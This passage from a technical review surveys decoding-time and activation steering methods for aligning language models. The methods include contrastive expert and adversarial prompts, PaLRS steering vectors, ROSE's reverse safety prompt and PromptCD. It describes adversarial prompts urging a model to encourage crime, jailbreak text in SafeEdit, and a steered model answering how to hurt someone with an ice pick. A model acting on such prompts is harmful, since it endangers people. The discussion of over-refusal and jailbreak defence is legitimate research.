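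The same idea worked for a rule that a program can check. The models had to write a sentence containing five given words, and their own failed attempts served as the bad examples. GPT-4 succeeded 85% of the time with no examples, 90% with two good examples, and 94% with one good and one bad example, labelled as such, plus an analysis.

A shared prompt relies on the model to interpret the labels correctly, and Pei and colleagues' toxicity experiment showed that merely mentioning an unwanted quality can encourage it. The subtraction formula, by contrast, always lowers the score of text that the bad examples make more likely, even if the model doesn't recognize those examples as bad.

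### Distilling examples into a pair of prompts

In another variant, Gao and Das kept only the model's written analysis and left the examples out of the final prompt. This saves space, but ChatGPT's grade on Reddit was 0.640, compared with 0.654 for the pair alone. They say such analyses are sometimes too vague to act on, partly because voters' preferences were inconsistent across examples.

Multi-objective contrastive alignment (MCA), which Fu, Hou and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, selects its examples more carefully and turns them into two opposed prompts. It needs a reward model for each objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, in order to build those prompts. The construction goes as follows:

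1. For each of a set of requests, sample four replies and score them with the reward model.
2. Show the two best replies to a language model as examples and ask for a new reply, which tends to score higher. Do the same with the two worst to get a lower-scoring one.
3. Score the new replies, keep the two best and two worst overall, and repeat, for three rounds in total.
4. Pick the two requests with the widest range between their highest and lowest rewards.
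5. Give a stronger model these requests with their best and worst replies, and ask it for an instruction that would encourage replies like the best ones. Do the same for the worst.
6. Work the instructions into an expert prompt, for the positive branch, and an adversarial prompt, for the negative branch.

Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro generated the additional replies. For a question about investing in a 401(k), an American retirement plan, the highest reward rose from 3.4 to 6.5 over the rounds and the lowest fell from 0.9 to −0.5. By the end, the best reply was a long list of steps and tips, and the worst digressed into a story about a middle school student whose parents were joining a plan.

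In that example, the longest replies in the pool for the helpfulness objective got longer with every round, and the correlation between a reply's length and its reward rose too. Reward models are known to favour long replies, so further rounds could have produced prompts that led to longer replies instead of better ones. Fu and colleagues therefore stopped after three rounds.

The finished prompts are short lists of advice. The expert prompt for helpfulness asks for detailed explanations, likely follow-up information and analogies. On HH-RLHF, a single adversarial prompt was used for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. It tells the model to give the bare minimum of information, encourage crime and use a monotone voice.

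During generation, MCA contrasts the two prompts at each token. With one objective, it uses the subtraction form with γ = 1 and a plausibility threshold of 0.1. The reward model no longer takes part. With n objectives, the score becomes

log Σᵢ wᵢ · p₊,ᵢ(token) / p₋,ᵢ(token)

where i runs over the objectives and the weights wᵢ, which the user chooses, add up to one.

The sum is inside the logarithm, so the formula averages the probability ratios rather than the contrasts, and one objective can easily override another. Suppose the expert prompt for helpfulness makes a token ten times as likely as the adversarial prompt does, while the one for harmlessness makes it a tenth as likely. With equal weights, the average ratio is 5.05, so the formula strongly favors the token over a neutral one with a ratio of 1. Averaging the contrasts would favor neither token. Even with 90% of the weight on harmlessness,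 the average ratio is 1.09, which still slightly favors the first token.

Where all objectives share an adversarial prompt, the denominator is the same in every term and the formula simplifies:

log Σᵢ wᵢ · p₊,ᵢ(token) − log p₋(token)

In one control experiment, Fu and colleagues dropped the adversarial prompt and used only the first term, which combines the expert prompts. The trade-off between objectives was worse throughout, so on HH-RLHF the subtraction itself improved the output. Replacing the constructed prompts with a bare keyword, such as a request for "helpfulness" answers, also gave worse results than the full method.

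For each objective separately, Fu and colleagues measured how much MCA raised the reward of models without instruction or preference training:

| | HH-RLHF, before | HH-RLHF, with MCA | SafeRLHF, before | SafeRLHF, with MCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, helpfulness | 1.43 | 1.76 | 1.66 | 1.98 |
| Phi-2, harmlessness | −0.53 | −0.20 | −0.54 | −0.06 |
| Phi-2, average | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
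| Llama-2-7b, helpfulness | 0.47 | 1.03 | 1.39 | 1.79 |
| Llama-2-7b, harmlessness | −0.17 | −0.03 | −0.55 | −0.56 |
| Llama-2-7b, average | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

Phi-2 has 2.7 billion parameters, and SafeRLHF is a dataset with separate human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. The averages combine two runs, one steered for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, so they do not describe a single set of replies that improved on both. Improving both at once is harder because the two rewards were negatively correlated among Phi-2's replies on HH-RLHF, with a rank correlation of −0.51.

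The weights let a user choose a point along that trade-off. When asked how to hurt a person with an ice pick, Llama-2-7b replied only "Hi there" with a weight of 0.9 on harmlessness, but answered the question with a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness.

Fu and colleagues used reward models both to build the prompts and to grade the replies, and they do not describe separate models for the two tasks. On HH-RLHF, the reward models that graded the replies were 73% to 74% accurate. Some of the gain may therefore reflect these models' biases, including a bias toward longer replies.

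### Averaging examples in activation space

Examples can also steer a model without being added to the prompt. These language models keep a vector for each token, which in Llama 3.1 8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. The vector passes through a series of layers, 32 in that model, and each layer computes an update from it and adds the update to it. The running total is called the residual stream, and after the last layer the model turns it into logits. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model generates text. Researchers had used it to change sentiment, truthfulness and the tendency to refuse requests before La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) applied it to preference pairs in *Toward Preference-Aligned Large Language Models via Residual-Based Model Steering*.

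Their method, PaLRS, works like this:

1. Draw 100 preference pairs at random from a dataset.
2. Run the model on each chosen and each rejected reply, without the question, and record the residual stream in the middle and later layers. The recordings come from the template tokens that mark the end of a message, by which point the model has processed the whole reply.
3. For each layer and token position, average the vectors of the chosen replies (μ₊) and of the rejected replies (μ₋), and subtract to get a direction, r = μ₊ − μ₋.
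4. Select the direction that lies most strongly along the average activation of the chosen replies, and rescale it to the length of that average. Call the result r̂.
5. During generation, replace the residual stream x at the selected layer with x + α · r̂, at every token.

α sets the strength of steering and is unrelated to the plausibility threshold. Leaving out the question is meant to keep its content from diluting the difference between good and bad replies.

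La Cava and Tagarelli chose mathematics and programming as test cases because a checker can mark the answers right or wrong. They built one direction from mathematics pairs and another from code pairs. All five models had already gone through instruction training, and some had also gone through preference training.

| Model | Maths problems (GSM8K), before | With the maths direction | Programming (HumanEval), before | With the code direction |
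|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34% | 41% | 38% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62% | 70% | 60% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 82% | 78% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 45% | 53% | 15% | 23% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 75% | 77% | 52% | 60% |

The gains are consistent, but they probably overstate what a first attempt would achieve. La Cava and Tagarelli report the best configuration for each model, chose data subsets and coefficients by grid search, and used reduced versions of the benchmarks. As a side effect, the code direction lowered the 1B model's maths score from 34% to 31% and the 3B model's from 62% to 57%. On five tests of general ability, the average change was about 1% or less for every model except the 3B one, which lost around 3% with the maths direction.

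Averaging makes sense only if the differences between chosen and rejected replies point in roughly the same direction across pairs. Otherwise, they partly cancel and the average describes none of them well. La Cava and Tagarelli support this assumption with a plot of the angle between the activations of the chosen and rejected replies in each pair. That angle measures how similar the two activations are, but not whether their difference resembles the differences in other pairs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) examines the similarity among the differences themselves and finds that it predicts how reliably a direction steers.

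The pairs can be synthetic. GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, made Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics by editing its weights with a short program. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that the edit is equivalent to activation steering with a strength that depends on the current activations. The small model tended to get stuck in loops, so Astra wrote short texts with and without repetition and built the steering direction from their difference. This worked substantially better than using the small model's real outputs, perhaps because the synthetic pairs differ in little besides the repetition.

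### How adding a direction differs from contrasting probabilities

PaLRS and token-by-token contrast both subtract a bad condition from a good one. Token-by-token contrast does this at every token of the current reply, whereas PaLRS does it once, using replies to other questions, and then adds the same vector whatever the request. PaLRS therefore needs only one forward pass per token and no additional prompt during generation, but its vector cannot adapt to what the preference means for a particular request.

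The effect of contrast is also easier to predict than the effect of adding a vector. With contrast, a simple formula gives the change in the odds between any two tokens. Adding a vector after the last layer would be nearly as simple, since apart from a final rescaling it would change each token's logit by a fixed amount in every context. PaLRS adds its vector in the middle of the network, and all the later layers process the altered activations. One vector can therefore have different effects in different contexts, but nobody can calculate the change in advance. *Steerable but Not Decodable* tested directions averaged from in-context demonstrations across 12 tasks and six models. These directions often steered successfully even where translating the middle layers directly into tokens could not recover the right answer, which illustrates how much the later layers contribute.

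Activation steering also has no equivalent of the plausibility threshold, and too large a vector produces incoherent text. The method requires access to a model's internals, while contrast requires only its output probabilities.

Preferences about mathematics and code are unusual because there is a right answer. For open-ended conversation, the evidence on steering with a single direction is mixed. In *DSPA*, Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built one direction from UltraFeedback's chosen and rejected replies as a baseline for their own method, and tested it on three models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. Scores on MT-Bench, with GPT-4o as the judge, rose from 3.91 to 4.32 for Gemma-2-2B and from 4.12 to 4.48 for Qwen3-8B, but fell slightly for Gemma-2-9B, from 4.39 to 4.36. Scores on AlpacaEval, which also uses a language model as judge, fell for all three.

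More data did little to improve the single direction. With 250 pairs instead of about 61,000, it scored 4.47 on the 9B model and 4.51 on Qwen3-8B, no worse than with the larger set, though it dropped to 3.97 on the 2B model. A few hundred pairs often appear to be enough to estimate the average, and the limitation appears to be using one average for every request.

Wedgwood and colleagues choose which activation features to change based on the prompt. They use sparse autoencoders to break activations down into separate features, then record which ones distinguish chosen from rejected replies for each kind of prompt. This raised MT-Bench scores on all three models, to 4.39, 5.02 and 4.86, but the AlpacaEval score still fell on Gemma-2-9B.

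The features also suggest what preference data contain. Of the 50 features that the method suppressed most often, 34 concerned the conduct of the conversation, such as filler phrases and polite openings, and 5 concerned subject matter. In a random sample of 50 features, 15 concerned conduct and 18 concerned subject matter. A language model assigned these categories and nobody checked them systematically, but the pattern is plausible because an average over thousands of unrelated questions retains what recurs in them, which is mostly the manner of conversation.

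Even some aspects of manner are hard to steer. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built mean-difference vectors for 36 writing preferences in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In both models, the vectors for bullet points, step-by-step structure, and formal or informal tone were among the most effective. Those for rhyme, screenplay format and the third person were among the least effective. The preferences that were easier to steer mostly affect the whole text and resemble what the models already tend to write, while rhyme matters only at the ends of lines. The vectors were built using short questions, and many had less effect when the models wrote emails and even less when they wrote summaries.

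### Evidence that directions do not behave linearly

Activation steering looks simple if we assume that pushing activations further along a direction gives more of the same quality, and that adding two directions gives both qualities at once. Both assumptions belong to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents concepts as directions in its activation space.

In November 2026, Hewitt published counterexamples to both in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model toward one of four tasks, depending only on how strongly the vector is added. In another experiment, two vectors each steered toward a different task, but their sum steered toward a third, unrelated task.

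One objection is that Hewitt used gradient descent to find vectors with these strange properties, whereas an average over preference pairs comes from ordinary text. Hewitt replies that averages of activations in a high-dimensional space are odd objects too, and that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly, and that someone might define "natural" directions in a way that excludes the counterexamples. The experiments show that later layers can respond in entirely different ways to a weak and a strong push along the same line, so a good result at one strength does not guarantee a good result at another. However, they do not show that the PaLRS directions change meaning as α grows.

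Results with ordinary averaged vectors also give reason for caution. In La Cava and Tagarelli's tests, accuracy rose at low or moderate strengths and then fell, and every model was oversteered at α = 1. The drop could simply come from steering too strongly. Adding vectors together is a more direct test. When Subbiah and colleagues combined two of their writing vectors, the average expression of the two traits dropped by 16 to 40 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model and the method of combining them. With four vectors, most methods left the traits unexpressed or worse.

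Overlap between the vectors does not fully explain this. One method removed the second vector's overlap with the first when both acted on the same layer, and expression still fell by 29 points in Qwen and 16 in Llama. Poorly tuned strengths may account for part of the loss, since the best settings for a combination are hard to find. Whatever the cause, someone who wants replies that are both concise and friendly cannot rely on combining a vector for each quality.

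A direction that works may also have little to do with how the model represents the preference. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows mathematically that large families of different vectors produce indistinguishable behaviour. Shukla tested this in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, using 950 concepts and four steering methods on Gemma-2-2B. If a steering vector encodes a concept, breaking the vector down with a sparse autoencoder should turn up the feature for that concept, but the matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time.

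## Contrasting opposed written instructions

The two branches can also differ only in a written instruction. A developer describes the desired behaviour in one prompt and puts the opposite instruction, or none, in the other, so nobody has to collect pairs of good and bad replies. MCA's expert and adversarial prompts were also instructions, but a language model wrote them using replies that a reward model had scored.

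A simpler alternative to these methods is to use the positive instruction alone as an ordinary system prompt. This gives the same prediction as the positive branch without the second forward pass. Only some of the papers compare the steered model with this baseline, which isolates the effect of the contrast. Comparing it with an unprompted model mixes that effect with the effect of the instruction.

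### Reversing a safety prompt

ROSE, an early method of this kind, uses a harmful system prompt as the negative instruction (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2024, *ROSE Doesn't Do That*). The positive instruction is Llama 2's standard system prompt, which describes a helpful, respectful and honest assistant that avoids harmful content. The negative instruction, or reverse prompt, describes a flattering, unhelpful and dishonest assistant that must answer every question, whatever the moral or legal constraints. ROSE combines the branches in the subtraction form without a plausibility threshold, with γ = 0.5 for written answers and 0.7 for multiple-choice questions.

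These experiments test whether contrast improves on prompting alone, because the baseline already had the safety prompt. On DangerousQA, a set of 200 harmful questions, ChatGPT judged 25% of Alpaca-7B's replies safe when the model had no system prompt. The safety prompt raised this by 44 points to 69%, and adding ROSE's contrast raised it another 7.5 points to 76.5%. Contrast added more for Alpaca-13B, raising the score from 71.5% to 85%.

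Gains on multiple-choice tests were smaller and varied between models. On CValues, where models pick the more responsible of two answers, ROSE added 3.7 points for Llama-2-7B-chat but only 0.06 for Qwen-chat-7B, which already scored 89%. Both models had been trained with RLHF.

Zhong and colleagues also varied the negative prompt, using Alpaca-7B and an average of three multiple-choice scores:

| Negative side | Average score |
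|---|---|
| None (safety prompt alone, no contrast) | 61.8 |
| No system prompt | 60.0 |
| Safety prompt rewritten with random words | 62.6 |
| Key words replaced by their opposites | 63.1 |
| Reverse prompt written by hand | 63.6 |

Using random words as the negative prompt still produced over two fifths of the full gain, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on the negative prompt being harmful. A nonsense prompt has the length and layout of a system prompt, and subtracting it may cancel their effect on the answer. An empty negative prompt cannot do this, and here it made the average worse than prompting alone.

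### A stated principle against none

OPAD (on-the-fly preference alignment via principle-guided decoding) nevertheless leaves the negative side without an instruction. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*, run the model once with a written principle and once without it, and treat the discrepancy as a reward. (*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) uses a default assistant prompt on the negative side instead.) For each candidate token, the reward r is the sum of the contrasts at the current position and the one before. The new probability is

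p(token) ∝ p₊(token) · exp(r/β)

This is the solution of the usual preference-training objective, with the principle-prompted model as the reference and β as the strength of the KL penalty. If r contains only the current token's contrast, taking logarithms gives

log p₊ + (1/β) · (log p₊ − log p₋)

which is the familiar form with a steering weight of 1/β. Zhu and colleagues set β to 1 for general preferences and 2 for personal ones, equivalent to γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.33.

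Including the contrast from the previous position improved the results. Against prompting with the principle, Vicuna-7B won 35.8% of comparisons and lost 23.5% with this term, but won 30.3% and lost 22.3% without it. The improvement is puzzling because the previous token is already fixed, so its contrast is the same for every candidate and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. The implementation presumably carries over the previous position's contrasts for the whole vocabulary, which would not cancel.

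This reward favors moving away from the unprompted model, which should bring the output closer to what people prefer. That argument rests on three conditions: the unprompted model matches people's preferences poorly, the principle describes those preferences well, and the unprompted model can already produce everything the prompted one can. Even then the argument is informal, because only some ways of moving away from a poor distribution lead to a better one. Zhu and colleagues expect OPAD to help when a model has the knowledge to answer well but follows the principle only partly.

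They tested this by comparing OPAD with the same principle used as an ordinary prompt. One set of requests came from HH-RLHF. The other, DSP, asked the model to answer as a researcher, a corporate manager, a poet or a talk show host. Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged the replies, and the remaining comparisons were ties:

| | HH-RLHF, OPAD wins | HH-RLHF, OPAD loses | DSP, OPAD wins | DSP, OPAD loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
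| Pythia-2.8B | 32.5% | 24.8% | 30.3% | 22.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 43.5% | 27.5% | 56.0% | 7.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 46.8% | 25.3% | 46.5% | 15.3% |
| Vicuna-33B | 35.5% | 27.3% | 39.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 29.8% | 14.0% | 40.8% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 20.0% | 7.3% | 24.5% | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.5% | 16.5% | 35.0% | 15.0% |

OPAD beat the plain prompt in every case, though by only 3 points for Llama-3.1-8B on HH-RLHF, where 64% of comparisons were ties. Zhu and colleagues suggest that small models lack the knowledge to answer well and large ones already follow the principle, so mid-sized models benefit most. If so, contrasting instructions should help less as models get better at following instructions. The larger margins on DSP fit this explanation, because chat models are trained to be helpful in general but not to talk like a poet.

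The contrast itself may matter more than the form of OPAD's reward. Zhu and colleagues also tested a simpler contrast between the same two prompts. On DSP, OPAD beat it 39.5% to 35.6% with Vicuna-7B, but lost 23.3% to 27.8% with Llama-3.2-3B.

### Setting the strength from a score

SDA (steering-driven distribution alignment) also contrasts an instruction with none, but adjusts the steering weight to each request. In the method that Xia and Deng (2026) describe in *SDA*, the model first answers without the instruction, and GPT-4.1 scores the answer S on a scale up to 100. The score sets a factor a:

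a = 2σ(100/S − 1) − 1

Here σ is the logistic function. The steering weight is a multiplied by a constant, so poor answers lead to stronger steering. For scores of 80, 50 and 20, a is 0.12, 0.46 and 0.96. A perfect answer gives a = 0, which leaves ordinary prompting with the instruction. SDA also lowers the sampling temperature at positions where the two branches disagree more.

Xia and Deng tested SDA on eight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They report average gains over the unsteered model of 64.4% in helpfulness, 30% in honesty and 11.5% in harmlessness, where a gain is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. The helpfulness and honesty figures exclude cases in which the unsteered model produced gibberish. Including those cases lowers the gains to 61.2% and 28.4%. The harmlessness figure already includes them. Some individual results were negative. On HarmfulQA,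 a set of harmful questions, the steered Vicuna-7B lost to the unsteered version on harmlessness more often than it won, by 8.6 points.

None of these comparisons shows how much the contrast contributes, because the unsteered model did not receive the instruction. Xia and Deng also compared SDA with Aligner, a trained model that rewrites answers, and tested SDA's components separately, but they did not test the instruction alone. GPT-4.1 also both set the steering strength and judged the results, so SDA may be partly fitted to GPT-4.1's preferences.

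### Near misses in the probabilities

*PromptCD* (February 2026) suggests that contrast might succeed where an instruction fails because an instruction can raise the wanted token's score without making it the top choice. Bi and colleagues studied this using questions paired with a false statement that the model should follow instead of its own knowledge. They compared the logit of each possible answer's first token before and after adding the false statement and a positive prompt.

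One question was about the official language of Marcellin Champagnat's country, France, and the added text said that the official language of France is English. In Llama-2-7B-chat, this text raised the logit of "English" from 12.2 to 17.1, moving it from fourth place to second, and lowered the logit of "French" from 19.3 to 17.6. "French" still led by 0.52, so greedy decoding still chose it.

Contrast can close such a gap. PromptCD uses a negative prompt that tells the model to answer from its own knowledge, which tends to favour "French". The method uses the subtraction form with γ = 0.5, so "English" comes out ahead if "French" leads by more than about 1.03 in the negative branch. Before Bi and colleagues added the false statement, "French" led by 7.1. If its lead in the negative branch were similar, "English" would be about 3 ahead after the subtraction.

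This works only when the wanted answer is already almost as likely as the top one. In another example, the text placed London in Australia, and the question was which continent the band Blur came from. "Australia" rose from twelfth place to third, but its logit was still 4.6 below that of "Europe", which makes it about a hundredth as likely. A plausibility threshold of 0.1 would discard it before the subtraction, however strongly the negative branch favoured "Europe".

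Bi and colleagues then tested PromptCD on four chat models, using different prompt pairs for different goals. The table gives percentages, and higher is better:

| | Llama-2-7B-chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Following supplied text (Natural Questions)* | | | | |
| Unsteered | 43.4 | 43.9 | 46.2 | 73.4 |
| Better of two prompts | 74.6 | 74.4 | 73.4 | 82.6 |
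| PromptCD | 76.0 | 72.7 | 86.2 | 90.4 |
| *Choosing the true answer (TruthfulQA, MC1)* | | | | |
| Unsteered | 33.7 | 32.0 | 48.6 | 46.9 |
| Best other method | 37.1 | 42.0 | 49.8 | 47.2 |
| PromptCD | 42.6 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 55.0 |
| *Defence success against attacks (SafeEdit)* | | | | |
| Unsteered | 40.6 | 12.2 | 9.9 | 17.6 |
| DINM | 90.0 | 99.3 | 35.8 | 26.7 |
| PromptCD | 96.7 | 95.3 | 38.7 | 76.0 |

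Only the tests of whether a model follows supplied text compare PromptCD with prompts that have the same purpose. One prompt asks for an answer based on the text, and the other presents the text as somebody's opinion and asks what that person thinks. Across three datasets and four models, the better prompt scored an average of about 20 points above the unsteered model, and PromptCD scored about 3 points above the better prompt. PromptCD beat the better prompt in ten of the twelve cases, with differences from −1.7 to +12.8 points. It also reduced answers from memory, which are measured separately because a reply can mention both the remembered answer and the one in the text. On Natural Questions, Mistral-7B's rate of answers from memory fell from 17% with the better prompt to 4% with PromptCD.

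TruthfulQA tests whether a model prefers true answers over common misconceptions. The evaluation compared PromptCD with two methods that contrast or track predictions across the model's layers, and with RECITE, which has the model recall relevant facts before answering. PromptCD had the highest MC1 score on all four models, although it improved Mistral-7B by only 2.2 points over the unsteered model. The evaluation did not test the honesty prompt alone.

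SafeEdit combines harmful questions with text designed to get around a model's safeguards. DINM, the strongest competing method, edits the weights of layers associated with toxic output. It beat PromptCD on Llama-3-8B, but its fluency score was 1.5, against 6.0 for PromptCD and 7.5 for the unsteered model. Mistral-7B was the hardest model to protect. When the harmful questions came without an attack, PromptCD raised Mistral-7B's share of safe replies from 34.4% to 86.7%, so the remaining failures come mostly from the attacks. The attack text is in both inputs and may override the positive instruction as well as the model's earlier training.

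The SafeEdit results also lack a row for the safety prompt alone, so they don't show how much of the rise from 40.6% to 96.7% on Llama-2-7B-chat came from the contrast. In ROSE's experiment with Alpaca-7B, most of the improvement over the unprompted model came from the instruction, but the split could differ with other models and attacks. PromptCD's figures are therefore best read as the combined effect of a prompt and a contrast.

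### Refusals and ordinary questions

A model can score well on harmful questions by refusing everything. Over-refusal means declining harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing time at an airport. XSTest, one of ROSE's benchmarks, contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones written to detect over-refusal, but Zhong and colleagues reported results only for the unsafe prompts.

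On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests used to test ordinary helpfulness, ROSE raised Alpaca-7B's win rate from 37.3% to 43.2% and Vicuna-7B's from 48.2% to 52.8%. Scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge across 57 subjects, barely changed. The AlpacaEval gain is plausible because the reverse prompt also asks for unhelpful and dishonest answers, so subtracting its effect favours helpfulness as well as safety. These results make a general loss of ability unlikely, but the tests contain few requests likely to provoke over-refusal.

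There is less evidence for PromptCD. "Helpfulness" in that paper means following supplied text, and the safety classifier only decides whether a reply is safe. Bi and colleagues measured side effects by counting how often an answer contained either the model's original answer or the one in the supplied text. This rate stayed within about 2 points of the unsteered model's, but removing the plausibility threshold lowered it from 78.9% to 30.7% on Llama-2-7B. The check shows that answers remained relevant under the prompts for following text, but not how a model steered for safety answers harmless questions.

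Xia and Deng scored helpfulness and harmlessness separately on harmful questions. SDA usually improved both, which refusing every question would be unlikely to do. But neither they nor Zhu and colleagues tested harmless questions that sound dangerous.

*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 papers, including the one on ROSE, and listed only five that had tested for over-refusal. It then tested eight methods on four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Methods that change the prompt tended to reduce unsafe replies, but could increase over-refusal and make answers less truthful and more biased. Methods that act on the output, such as contrastive decoding, modestly improved safety and truthfulness, usually with little effect on usefulness. Contrasting opposed instructions belongs partly to both groups, because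 its positive branch is a prompted model. It could therefore inherit the prompt's tendency to over-refuse and amplify it.

### Preferences that are hard to put into words

Steering by instruction also requires someone to state the preference. OPAD replaces the human choices recorded in HH-RLHF with a paragraph advising the model to avoid errors, decline dangerous requests, keep trying to solve the user's problem, stay on topic and add background information. The paragraph omits anything else that influenced the annotators, as well as how they weighed one consideration against another.

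Contrast can also make a model follow an instruction too literally. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user remarks that Irish people are said to be alcoholics. With the principle as an ordinary prompt, the model called this a common stereotype. With the simpler contrast, its reply included a passage labelled "Background information" that defined alcoholism and listed its causes. This reply obeyed the principle but hardly addressed the remark. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that OPAD can also adhere too strictly to a principle and become formulaic.

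The evaluation can hide this loss. For HH-RLHF, the judge's instructions repeated much of the principle, including the request for background information. For DSP, the judge chose the reply that better fitted the role. A win therefore shows that the model followed the stated principle more closely, but the principle may not have captured what people wanted.

Personal taste is especially hard to state. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Drift*, point to psychological research on how poorly people report their own mental processes, and argue that what users say they want often differs from what they choose. Their method keeps written instructions but uses a person's choices to decide how much each one should count. It works as follows:

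1. Start with a base system prompt, such as "You are an AI assistant", and make about 40 variants that each add one attribute, such as "emotional" or "concise".
2. Collect 50 to 100 pairs of replies in which the user preferred one to the other.
3. For each reply and attribute, compute the contrast between the variant and the base prompt.
4. For each attribute, subtract the rejected reply's contrast from the chosen one's, and average over the pairs. Call the result dᵢ.
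5. Turn these averages into weights, pᵢ = dᵢ / √(Σⱼ dⱼ²).
6. Keep the attributes with the largest positive or negative weights. The experiments used seven.
7. During generation, add the weighted contrasts to the logits of the frozen model.

One participant in PRISM, a dataset of real people's choices, used language models only to learn languages. The largest difference was 1.46 for "concise", compared with −1.19 for "old-fashioned", −1.10 for "exclamatory" and −1.09 for "proverb". If these were the only attributes, their weights would be 0.60, −0.49, −0.45 and −0.45, respectively. A negative weight reverses the contrast, so steering would make the replies less old-fashioned. Nobody had to tell the system about these preferences.

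Kim and colleagues simplify the Bradley–Terry model so that the weights can be found without gradient descent. They maximise the sum of reward differences between chosen and rejected replies while keeping the length of the weight vector fixed. For a single pair, this gives the same weights as maximising the predicted probability of the user's choice. With many pairs it is only an approximation, because the logistic function would give less influence to pairs that the weights already rank correctly by a wide margin. The simplification leaves little room for overfitting when there are only a few dozen examples.

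For one PRISM participant, 50 examples were enough to predict about 70% of held-out choices. On Perspective, a dataset in which GPT-4 chose replies for invented people, ordinary reward models trained on fewer than 500 examples predicted fewer than 60%. To generate text, Kim and colleagues computed the contrasts with a small model and used them to steer a larger one with the same tokeniser. With 100 examples per invented person, Llama-8B steered by Llama-1B beat the unsteered model in 61% of comparisons scored by a reward model and 63% of those scored by a GPT judge. Gemma-9B steered by Gemma-2B did about as well. Kim and colleagues claim in the paper that their method outperforms RLHF, but in a workshop abstract they call the results "comparable" to it. The stronger claim depends on limiting the RLHF baselines to 100 examples too.

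The main comparison does not include a system prompt that simply describes the person, although Perspective contains such descriptions. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the fitted weights beat a good written profile.

*Drift* is also limited by its list of attributes. It can learn that someone likes concise, unemotional replies, but not a preference that no combination of the attributes expresses. When Kim and colleagues cut the list from 40 attributes to 10, predictions became only slightly worse. The decline was somewhat larger for the real people in PRISM than for the invented ones, which suggests that real preferences are harder to describe with a few adjectives. Kim and colleagues could not ask the PRISM participants to judge the steered replies, so the win rates come entirely from simulated users whose tastes had been written down in advance.

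## Why the difference can stand in for a reward

Steering by contrast uses log p₊ − log p₋ as a score and treats a higher value as a sign of a better token or reply. Both branches only predict text, so using their difference to measure quality needs justification. Researchers have offered two arguments. One uses Bayes' rule to interpret the difference as a classifier's output, and the other uses the formula behind DPO.

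### From Bayes' rule to a classifier

Suppose every reply to a request x comes from one of two sources, a good one that writes what people prefer and a bad one that writes what they do not. Someone reads a reply y and wants to know which source wrote it. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

P(good | x, y) / P(bad | x, y) = [p(y | x, good) / p(y | x, bad)] · [P(good | x) / P(bad | x)]

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

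log p(y | x, good) − log p(y | x, bad) = log-odds(good | x, y) − log-odds(good | x)

If the positive branch behaves like the good source and the negative branch like the bad one, the left side is the contrast. The last term depends only on how common good replies to this request are, so it is the same for every reply. Ranking replies by their contrast is therefore the same as ranking them by the probability that the good source wrote them.

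For example, if the good source is three times as likely as the bad one to write a certain reply, and both sources write equally often, the reply has a 75% chance of being good. If only one reply in ten comes from the good source, the chance falls to 25%, but the ranking of the replies does not change.

The contrast can also take the place of the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. If a reader knows that each source wrote one of two replies, y₁ and y₂, the probability that the good source wrote y₁ is σ(contrast of y₁ − contrast of y₂).

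When the negative branch is the base distribution, the contrast equals log P(good | x, y) − log P(good | x), the pointwise mutual information between the reply and the good source. If the base distribution is a mixture of the good and bad sources, this contrast ranks replies in the same order as one that uses the bad source as the negative branch, but its score has a ceiling. If a quarter of the base model's replies are good, no reply can score above log 4, or 1.39. The bad source therefore separates good replies from very good ones more sharply. Two replies that are 99% and 99.9% likely to be good differ by 2.3 when the negative branch is the bad source, but by only 0.009 when it is the base distribution.

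Bi and colleagues describe PromptCD's subtraction as equivalent to maximising mutual information with the positive prompt. The equivalence is exact only when γ = 1 and the negative branch is the base distribution, but PromptCD uses γ = 0.5 and an opposed prompt for the negative branch.

The Bayesian argument depends on three premises. Adding examples or instructions must shift the model's predictions roughly as Bayes' rule would. The two sources must differ only in the preference. Finally, both branches must give the replies enough probability for the ratio to be meaningful.

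### Whether conditioning works like Bayesian updating

A model trained on text by many kinds of writers predicts better if it can infer from the context which kind is writing. According to *Learning Source Structure* (2026), Xie and colleagues proposed in 2022 that in-context learning is an implicit inference of this sort. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits the error of in-context predictions into two parts. The "Bayes gap" is the distance between the model and an ideal Bayesian predictor, and the "posterior variance" is the uncertainty that even the ideal predictor would still have. The premise requires a small Bayes gap. Even with no gap, two or three examples may not be enough to determine which of their features people preferred.

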